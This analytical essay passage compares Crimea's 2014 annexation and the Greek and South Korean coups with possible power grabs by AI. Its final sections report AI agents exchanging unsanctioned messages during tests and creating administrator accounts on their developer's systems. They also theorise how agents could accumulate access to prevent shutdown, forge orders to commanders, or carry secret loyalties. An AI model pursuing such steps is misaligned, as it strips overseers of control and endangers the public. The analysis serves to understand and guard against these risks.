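| 16 to 18 March | Crimea holds the referendum and Russia annexes it | The United States and the European Union impose sanctions on individuals |

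Russia's force was small at first. On 28 February, according to Kofman and colleagues, it had one incomplete brigade of naval infantry and several hundred special forces soldiers, with no tanks or artillery. Ukraine had at least 15,000 personnel in Crimea and 41 tanks. When Ukrainian fighter aircraft took off that day, Russia stopped sending helicopters.

Russian forces surrounded Ukraine's bases, blocked its ships in harbour and cut telephone lines to the mainland. After about a week, Kyiv had lost effective control of its units in Crimea. Once regular Russian army units began arriving with artillery and air defences, Ukraine had no realistic chance of a successful counterattack. About six people died during the operation.

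### Why Ukraine did not fight

Russian soldiers wore no insignia, and some pretended to be local police. On 27 February, *Between Russia and Ukraine, a Standoff Arises Over Crimea* (2014), by the geopolitical analysis firm RANE, still described the occupation as the work of protesters. Kofman and colleagues think the deception also left Ukraine's leaders unsure what Russia wanted.

The soldiers' disguise did more to delay proof of Russia's involvement than to keep Ukraine's leaders from knowing about it. On 28 February, the acting president, Oleksandr Turchynov, told Ukraine's security council that Russia's military leadership was seriously considering annexation, according to the official transcript, which Ukraine published in 2016. The prime minister, Arseniy Yatseniuk, asked for photographs and video of the soldiers to show foreign governments.

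The government's weakness mattered more. RFE/RL's *Behind Closed Doors* describes the new authorities as close to panic after less than a week in power. They met in an unsecured room, and the treasury was empty. The defence minister, Ihor Teniukh, told them that at most 2,000 of the 15,000 troops in Crimea would use their weapons if ordered. Many were locals who had joined for the pay. He was probably right to doubt them, because Ukraine later announced that only 6,500 of its 18,000 soldiers and family members in Crimea had chosen to leave for the mainland.

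Above all, the council feared a wider war. Euromaidan Press' *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation?* (2019) gives an abridged English version of the discussion. Teniukh counted 38,000 Russian troops along Ukraine's border and could gather only about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers from the whole country. He warned that if the Russians crossed the border in the morning, they would be in Kyiv by evening. The head of the security service reported that the United States and Germany had both asked Ukraine not to start any military action, because they believed Putin would use it as a reason to invade. Kyiv Post's *2014 meeting shows nation's perilous state* recounts that the speaker of Russia's lower house phoned during the meeting with threats from Putin. Turchynov then asked who supported martial law, and only he did.

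Kofman and colleagues attribute Russia's success partly to its acting faster than Ukraine could make decisions. But Ukraine's leaders made their main decision, not to fight, within about a day. They kept to it during the two weeks before the referendum, when critics think they could have mobilised. Extra time might have helped them find loyal troops, but the Russian army would still have been on their border.

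Russia's speed may also have kept Ukraine's leaders from discovering that they had overestimated its forces. Teniukh told the council that Russia had more than 20,000 combat troops in Crimea, but Kofman and colleagues put the whole Black Sea Fleet, including its sailors, at about 12,000. Ukraine's leaders therefore believed they were outnumbered when they may have had the larger force, at least on paper.

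Russia might also have backed down if Ukraine had resisted early. Kofman and colleagues doubt that Russia had decided on annexation long in advance, and they think disguising its troops left it free to withdraw if the operation went badly. But Ukraine's leaders would have had to risk their capital to find out.

### Taking slightly less than the victim would fight for

A state that wants its neighbour's land can threaten war unless the neighbour hands it over, or it can just take the land. The political scientist Dan Altman counted both in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017). States seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). In the same period, they gained territory through public threats only 13 times. The count leaves out any gains from secret threats, but there would have to be many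 of those to close the gap.

Another political scientist, Ahmer Tarar, published a mathematical model of the tactic in 2016. The attacker takes slightly less than the victim would fight to recover. The victim can then save more by accepting the loss than by going to war. In a simple version, the victim fights only if

chance of success × value of the land > cost of the war

War on the Rocks, a defence website, reports that Tarar attributes the tactic to a commitment problem, in which a promise is unreliable because the side making it would later gain by breaking it. For example, a government that agreed under threat to hand over an island next month could spend the month fortifying it.

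Speed matters in this theory because land is usually easier to defend than to recover. Suppose the victim faces these two choices, with invented numbers.

| | Defend the land | Recover it later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 50% |
| Cost of fighting | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Victim fights if the land is worth more than | $5 billion | $20 billion |

A slow attacker gives the victim time to send troops, so it can take only land worth less than $5 billion without a war. A fast attacker can take land worth almost $20 billion, because the victim would have defended the land given time but won't fight to retake it. An even faster attacker can't take more, because the $20 billion limit depends on the cost of retaking the land.

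The attacker also has to guess these numbers. If the victim actually puts its chance of recovering the land at 60 per cent and the cost at $6 billion, it will fight for anything worth more than $10 billion, including land worth $19 billion that the attacker hoped to take without a war.

Altman found that attackers have increasingly chosen places with few people and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to start a war. But Crimea had two million people and thousands of Ukrainian troops. Russia could still take it because its army on Ukraine's border made resistance look hopeless and potentially ruinous. That army probably contributed more to the result than the speed of the soldiers in Crimea.

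### One slice at a time

An attacker can repeat a fait accompli through *salami tactics*, a series of small gains, none of which seems worth a war. The name comes from cutting a sausage into thin slices. After each gain, the victim must start the fighting to restore the old position. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote that the former defender becomes "the potential challenger".

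The series works only if the victim expects each slice to be the last, or nearly so. Suppose the country in the example is worth $100 billion to its government, and the attacker takes a tenth of it. Recovering land worth $10 billion isn't worth a war that costs $10 billion and has an even chance of success. But if the government thinks that accepting the loss carries a risk above one in nine of losing everything else, it should fight, provided that winning would end the danger:

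50% × ($10 billion + 1/9 × $90 billion) = $10 billion

An attacker therefore has good reason to promise to go no further. When Putin announced the annexation on 18 March, he told Ukrainians not to believe people who said other regions would follow. Within weeks, Russian-backed armed groups were seizing buildings in eastern Ukraine. This time Ukraine sent its army, and Kofman and colleagues note that Russia had to invade with regular units in August to get the leverage it wanted.

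A defender can make small seizures harder by threatening war if the attacker crosses a stated line, but the attacker will look for a move that the threat does not clearly cover. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that unclear lines are particularly easy to exploit. Because the armed men who stormed Crimea's parliament were unidentified, it was less obvious that Russia had crossed a line than if its soldiers had done so in uniform.

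Altman's preferred remedy is often a tripwire, a small force from a powerful ally stationed where the attacker can't avoid it. In slides for NSI (2018), a company that does research for the US military, he gives West Berlin in the Cold War as the precedent. The Soviet Union could have taken the city from the American, British and French soldiers there, but only by killing some of them, and their governments would then have found it very hard not to fight. A tripwire works however fast the attacker moves, because the seizure itself starts the war. Altman warns that placing one can also provoke an opponent.

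### Warnings that nobody acts on

Russia gave signs of its intentions before it seized the Crimean parliament. On 24 February, Russian armoured vehicles drove into a square in Sevastopol in breach of the agreement with Ukraine. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) argues that most victims of sudden attacks had plenty of warning and missed chances to act on it. His cases include the German attacks of 1940 and 1941, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab–Israeli wars.

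Acting on a false alarm is expensive. In the spring of 1973, when Egypt seemed about to attack, Israel raised its readiness at considerable cost, and no attack came. In October, Israel put off full mobilisation until the morning Egypt attacked. Russia had made this problem worse for its neighbours since 2013 by frequently ordering large exercises without notice. The exercise Putin ordered on 26 February 2014, involving 150,000 troops, looked much like the earlier ones, but it helped to hide the movement of units towards Crimea.

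Leaders also fear that preparing for an attack will cause one. Stalin avoided defensive measures that might look provocative in 1941, and Germany invaded anyway. Yuliya Tymoshenko, who led the largest party in Ukraine's parliament, also urged restraint on 28 February 2014, telling the council that no tank should leave its barracks. Russia didn't try to take Kyiv until 2022. Her caution may have given Ukraine valuable time, or Russia may have been bluffing.

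Betts treats surprise as a matter of degree, and Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also rejects the simple division of warnings into successes and failures. Crimea supports both views, because Ukraine's leaders understood the danger early enough to discuss it while the Russian force was still small, but had few options they were willing to use.

An attacker doesn't need to be especially fast against a victim who hesitates in this way. Germany, for example, spent months assembling its armies on the Soviet border.

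### The Falklands, Kuwait and Kyiv

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands and Iraq seized Kuwait much faster than Russia seized Crimea. Both countries lost the territory they had taken, so a quick seizure is not enough to keep it.

| Target | Time to seize it | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falkland Islands, 1982 | 1 day | Britain sends a fleet | Britain recovers them after about 10 weeks |
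| Kuwait, 1990 | About 2 days | The United States leads a coalition | The coalition frees it after about 7 months |
| Crimea, 2014 | 19 days to annexation | No military counterattack | Russia keeps it |
| Kyiv, 2022 | Never taken | Ukraine fights from the first day | Russia withdraws after about 5 weeks |

Argentina's military rulers misjudged how much Britain valued the Falklands. The islands looked like an ideal target because they had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines, and lay some 13,000 kilometres from Britain. The rulers did not expect Britain to fight for them, but Britain cared about its reputation and about islanders who wanted to stay British. Capturing the islands faster would not have corrected Argentina's mistake.

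In 1990, Iraq seized all of Kuwait, which had about a tenth of the world's known oil. Kuwait couldn't drive Iraq out alone, but other governments feared that Saudi Arabia might be next. They had months to assemble an army, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter them. In 2014, no ally of Ukraine was willing to fight nuclear-armed Russia for Crimea.

The attack on Kyiv is the closest comparison, because Russia again relied on elite troops to win quickly. On 24 February 2022, Russian helicopters landed soldiers at Hostomel airport, just outside the city, so that transport aircraft could bring in more. Ukrainian forces fought back the same day and kept the aircraft from landing. *Tales of the Unexpected*, a study of Russian surprise attacks, describes Hostomel as more the exception than the rule among such operations. Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* notes that Ukraine's resilience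 surprised both Russia and the United States.

By 2022, Ukraine had spent eight years rebuilding its army, so it had a better chance of resisting successfully than in 2014. It also had more to lose, because Russia was trying to take the capital and replace the government, and Ukraine's leaders could not save the rest of the country by giving up a part. An article in War on the Rocks had warned after the annexation that Crimea was no basis for judging how well Russia's forces would coordinate a complex attack against a capable enemy. The light, fast units that had taken Crimea without resistance were poorly suited to holding an airport under fire.

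### Small gains by AI agents

AI agents might keep small gains for the same reason that states do. A company that would lose £1 million by suspending its agents for a day may tolerate an unauthorised step that seems likely to cost it £50,000, then another. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym tests continue in June 2026 even though they knew that agents were exchanging messages. Those agents had no plan to wear down OpenAI's resistance, but agents with such a plan could have exploited the same reluctance to stop the tests.

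A company can often reverse a small gain by AI agents more easily than a state can recover land, because it can cancel a stolen password or restore an altered file without starting a war. Acting before the company can respond therefore gives the agents little advantage, unless they do something the company can't undo, such as stealing a secret or running a copy of their own software elsewhere.

The Russian soldiers in Crimea were also backed by an army. Agents would need another way to deter resistance, and dependence on AI could provide one. A hospital whose records, rotas and equipment all relied on the same agents might tolerate a lot of misbehaviour before switching them off.

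A bid for total control is different because governments and the public would stand to lose so much that, in the formula, even a poor chance of success would justify a very destructive war. The attacker would first have to remove their means of fighting back, reducing that chance almost to zero. War on the Rocks discusses a limited version of this, in which a disabling cyber attack leaves American leaders to choose between war and a political compromise.

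Attempts to disable an opponent can fail badly. In December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank or damaged about 20 American ships at Pearl Harbor in two hours. But the carriers were at sea, and the attack left the fuel stores and repair yards largely intact. The United States repaired most of the ships and fought until Japan surrendered. Agents seeking total control would have to disable far more, including submarines and other weapons they might not be able to reach through any network.

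AI agents could instead use small gains to prepare for the larger attempt. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts on OpenAI's own systems. Agents that wanted control could quietly collect such accounts on the systems that people would need in order to shut the agents down. Each account might look like a minor security problem, and by the time the agents revealed their aim, the defenders might no longer be able to stop them.

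## The coups in Greece in 1967 and South Korea in 2024

In a coup, a small group inside a state, usually army officers, seizes power illegally, and it often succeeds or fails within a day. In Greece, a few officers took power overnight on 21 April 1967, and their regime lasted seven years. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the evening of 3 December 2024 and had to lift it six hours later. Neither group had a larger army waiting across a border, as Russia had in 2014, so both depended on people who could have refused to help.

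### Athens before dawn

Greece's king had dissolved parliament for an upcoming election, and many officers feared that the centre-left would win. Some generals were discussing a coup, but two colonels, Georgios Papadopoulos and Nikolaos Makarezos, and a brigadier, Stylianos Pattakos, acted first.

Pattakos commanded the army's tank training centre in Athens. His tanks drove into the city at about 2 am. Other units took the defence ministry and the main communications centres. Small teams with prepared lists arrested politicians, including the prime minister, at home.

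The plotters commanded only a small part of the army. To control the rest, they seized its chief of staff, Grigorios Spandidakis, and persuaded him to join them. The army then carried out Prometheus, an existing plan for suppressing a communist uprising. Officers outside Athens who knew nothing of the plot received an order they had prepared for, on the authority of the general entitled to give it.

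At about 6 am, the radio announced the suspension of parts of the constitution in the name of King Constantine II, who had not signed the decree. Tanks surrounded the king's residence outside Athens. He hesitated, but swore in the new government later that day. The public offered little open resistance. Most of the people who could have organised it were under arrest, and there was no parliament that could meet.

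Constantine tried to remove the colonels on 13 December. He flew to northern Greece, where several generals supported him, but officers below them sided with the colonels and arrested the generals. Few people heard the king's radio appeal, and he fled to Italy the next day.

### Luttwak's handbook

*Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), by the strategist Edward Luttwak, describes how plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. They can do this without defeating the army, as long as they keep the units near the capital from intervening while their own teams seize broadcasting stations, telephone exchanges, main roads and government offices, and arrest anyone who could lead a response. Officials elsewhere then keep taking orders from the same offices, although different people now occupy them.

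Speed is essential in this account because the plotters are weaker than the forces they have not recruited. Recruiting more people would strengthen them but also make a leak more likely. They therefore start with few troops and have to finish before loyal commanders find out what is happening, decide what to do and move their units.

Luttwak thought a coup needs a centralised state, because plotters can't seize power in one city if power is spread over many. He also thought coups work best where few people take part in politics. Greece met the first condition but not obviously the second, since huge crowds had protested in Athens in 1965 after the king forced out an elected prime minister. The colonels avoided such crowds by acting while people slept.

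### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon was already president, so his attempt was a self-coup. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* defines this as a leader's use of illegal means to paralyse other state institutions. Yoon had to paralyse the National Assembly, where the opposition held a majority. South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if more than half of the Assembly's 300 members vote for it. To keep martial law in force, Yoon had to stop 151 members from voting to lift it, and those members had to hold one room long enough to vote.

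| Time | Yoon and his forces | The Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television | Legislators and citizens start travelling to the building |
| 22:48 | Special forces ask to fly helicopters through restricted airspace | The opposition leader starts a live broadcast from his car at about this time |
| 23:04 | Police have blocked the entrances | Legislators climb the fences |
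| 23:31 | The helicopters get permission to fly | |
| 23:50 | Helicopters approach | Staff pile furniture against the doors |
| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and get in | |
| 00:48 | At about this time, Yoon orders commanders to drag the legislators out | The session opens |
| 01:02 | | Legislators vote 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| 01:11 | Soldiers start to leave | |
| 04:30 | The cabinet lifts martial law | |

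The legislators acted quickly partly because the rules on who could overrule a president, and with how many votes, were already decades old. Some opposition politicians had also been warning since September that Yoon might declare martial law.

About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, but enough legislators still got in to win the vote. When soldiers got inside, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers. Kwak Nohyun (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, credits the result to the citizens who gathered outside, hesitant troops, quick legislators, and the members of Yoon's own party who voted against him. By most accounts, there were 18 such members. Their votes showed that opposition to Yoon crossed party lines, but the 172 opposition members present could have won without them.

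Yoon's orders went unfulfilled at many levels:

- The army command responsible for Seoul's airspace refused the helicopters for 43 minutes because nobody would tell it what the flights were for.
- The special forces commander said he kept live ammunition from individual soldiers and told them not to enter the chamber.
- Some soldiers on their way to the election commission stopped at motorway services, and others ate noodles in a shop.
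- The deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help arrest politicians.
- Nobody cut the electricity and water at the news organisations that Yoon wanted to silence.

The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that he had ordered troops to break down the doors and bring out the people inside, according to the translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). This finding contradicts Yoon's later claim that he had meant only to warn the public about the opposition. If that claim were true, his failure would be weak evidence of how hard it is to seize a state. The court also concluded that the quick vote had been possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police".

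Luttwak's theory explains part of Yoon's failure. The Greek plotters worked in secret for about four hours before announcing anything. Yoon announced martial law first, and soldiers entered the Assembly more than two hours later. He had little choice but to announce it first, because the legal power he relied on begins with a declaration. Without one, his commanders would have had even less reason to obey.

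A faster operation might have stopped the vote. If the helicopters had received permission immediately and every other step had taken the same time, soldiers would have entered at about 23:53, more than an hour before the vote instead of 26 minutes. But their commander would still have told them to stay out of the chamber, so the extra time would have helped Yoon only if soldiers had used it to keep legislators from reaching the chamber.

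### Singh's coordination game

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains coups by what soldiers expect one another to do. He compiled a list of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed, and interviewed participants for roughly 300 hours. He argues that most soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side. He rejects the idea that coups are like battles, which the stronger force wins, or like elections, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

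Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player's best choice is to do what the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. In a simple version, a soldier who has to choose should join the plotters only if

chance that the coup succeeds > cost of joining a loser ÷ (cost of joining a loser + cost of opposing a winner)

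Suppose that joining a failed coup means 20 years in prison and opposing a successful one means 5. The soldier should join only if the coup has more than an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. But that chance depends on what other soldiers do, and they are making the same calculation.

This can make the outcome very sensitive to small differences. Suppose the first of ten commanders will rebel whatever happens, the second will join once one other has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up joining. If the second commander instead waits for two others, the coup stops with one, even though the other nine are as willing as before. But if the first commander then seizes a radio station and falsely announces that five have joined, and the others believe it, the next five join, and then the remaining four do too.

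Singh therefore expects plotters to act as if they had already won. He finds a strong correlation between success and the ability to project control. Existing strength may explain part of this correlation, since plotters who are already strong can more easily seize a radio station and sound confident. His case studies offer some evidence on this point because they draw on interviews with coup participants and bystanders in Ghana, as Sutton notes in a review. However, people who changed sides may misremember or conceal their reasons.

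Rank matters for the same reason. In Singh's data, coup attempts by the most senior officers succeed most often, and those by the lowest ranks least often. A general can call a meeting or send an order through normal channels, and those who receive it tend to assume the army has decided. Colonels and majors command troops more directly and can deploy them faster, but they have to convince people who outrank them.

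The Greek colonels succeeded by quickly obtaining the authority they lacked. Their tanks took Athens, as Luttwak would recommend, but could not have fought the whole army. The chief of staff's support and a decree supposedly from the king made it look as if the army and the palace had already accepted the coup. When the king moved against the colonels in December, he had the senior officers on his side but lost, because the colonels by then held the capital and its radio, and most officers had reason to expect them to win.

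South Korea fits Singh's theory less neatly. Yoon and his defence minister outranked every general, yet their orders stalled. The theory does explain why the soldiers left nine minutes after the vote. Live broadcasts let everyone learn at once that Yoon had lost his legal basis, so each soldier also knew that the others had probably heard. But the special forces commander had refused, before the vote, to clear the chamber. He said he had judged the order illegal, which suggests that he cared about more than who would win. He said this while at risk of prosecution, so his explanation may be incomplete.

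Soldiers in Seoul could also obey slowly, an option the simple formula leaves out. This was less dangerous than open refusal and would look less guilty than enthusiasm if Yoon lost. Slow obedience favours whichever side can win if nothing further happens. That side was the plotters in Athens, once they had taken the city and arrested the government, and the legislators in Seoul, who would succeed unless somebody dragged them out.

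### Punishment after the fact

In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. His defence minister received 30 years and the national police chief 12, as Koo reports in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*. The police chief had testified that he ignored a request to track politicians for arrest, but his officers had blocked the Assembly. Prosecutors are still asking for the death penalty, and an appeals court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

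Such sentences make it riskier to join a coup that might fail, so future plotters will have to look more certain to win. South Korea has also punished a coup leader who succeeded. General Chun Doo-hwan seized power in 1979 and 1980 and ruled until 1988, but in 1996 a court sentenced him to death, which was reduced to life in prison on appeal. The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) notes that Yoon heard his verdict in the same courtroom as Chun. An officer deciding whether to obey Yoon could not assume that he would stay out of prison even if the coup succeeded.

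Greek courts convicted the colonels in 1975, after their regime collapsed over a disastrous intervention in Cyprus. Fear of prison would affect the people AI agents asked for help, though not the agents themselves.

### Forged orders

AI agents could do several of a coup plotter's jobs faster than people can. They could track hundreds of politicians at once, write and send orders to every unit in the same minute, and imitate a commander's voice on the telephone. A similar forgery, a decree in the king's name, helped the Greek colonels in 1967.

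But an agent that imitated Yoon perfectly would have had no more authority than Yoon himself, and many people didn't carry out his real orders. Forgery works better when the order seems harmless. The officers who controlled Seoul's airspace held up the helicopters because they didn't know why they were flying, and a convincing false explanation might have prevented most of the 43-minute delay. Loyal units would be even more likely to obey a forged order to stay in their barracks, since obeying would require no action.

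False messages could also have affected the vote. It passed with 39 more votes than it needed, so keeping 40 of those legislators away would have defeated it. Members of the governing party did get conflicting instructions that night, without AI, when their floor leader told them to gather at party headquarters while the party's leader was calling them to the Assembly. An agent could have sent every legislator a different message in a colleague's voice. Many would have seen through it or telephoned to check, but the agent would have needed to mislead only 40 of them for two hours.

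In Singh's theory, the most dangerous use of speed would be to call every commander at once and tell each that the others had joined. A human plotter has to make those calls one after another, which gives the commanders time to compare notes, but AI agents could finish before they did. Armies can protect themselves by confirming unusual orders in person or through a separate channel, which takes a few minutes. If commanders discovered one forgery, they might stop trusting genuine orders too. That would paralyse the army, which helps an attacker only if the attacker already has what it needs.

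All these methods rely on people with weapons. Agents could delay a vote with false messages, but somebody would have to stop the legislators from voting the next morning. To stay in power, agents with no human allies would have to keep deceiving soldiers, who could talk to one another and see what was happening. A president or general who used agents would be in a stronger position, because the soldiers would have a real superior to obey.

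### Replacing the soldiers

People can stop a coup by refusing to help only if the plotters need them. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that need. Even dictators now rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If AI systems did both jobs, a few people, or even one, could take over a country without persuading anyone else to help.

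Their report describes three dangers. Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that machines bought to serve the state would actually obey one person. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, design weapons and attack computer networks.

In their view, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Wiblin (2025) lists three routes to a coup: taking over an existing army, building a private one, and using AI to dismantle the checks on an elected government.

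Davidson and his co-authors assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields. This is a much stronger assumption than the argument from speed relies on, but parts of their case would hold without it. Yoon's forces lacked willingness more than speed or skill. Just over 200 soldiers flew to the Assembly in Seoul, and if they had been robots with the abilities of ordinary soldiers and complete loyalty to Yoon, they might well have cleared the chamber in the 26 minutes before the vote.

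One objection is that somebody has to give the machines weapons first. A government would have to buy robots or drones in large numbers over several years, and officials, legislators and officers could refuse or insist on safeguards. Plotters would therefore need consent in the years before the coup rather than on the night itself. Opponents would have far more time to respond, but the danger would be less obvious than soldiers breaking the legislature's windows, because few legislators could recognise a hidden loyalty in a military program.

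Developers could also build AI that refuses illegal orders. In a case about Yoon's instructions to his staff, a South Korean appeals court held that human officials don't have to follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. But an AI soldier would need to judge within minutes whether an order was lawful, and a declaration of martial law is designed to look lawful. The safeguard would also fail if the plotters could rewrite the AI's rule against illegal orders.

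To guard against that, Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse, and share their best systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments oversee these companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If two suppliers' machines guarded a parliament, a plotter who controlled one supplier would still have to get past the other's machines. The plotter could not be sure which side those machines would take, which recreates some of the uncertainty that Singh describes. Using several suppliers works only if they are really independent, and models from different companies often make similar mistakes.

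A commenter on an online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily rely on people to control the AI while using the AI to overpower people. An AI with its own aims could then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but not one who felt sure of the AI's loyalty. If that plotter was wrong, disarming the human soldiers would have removed the people best able to stop the AI.
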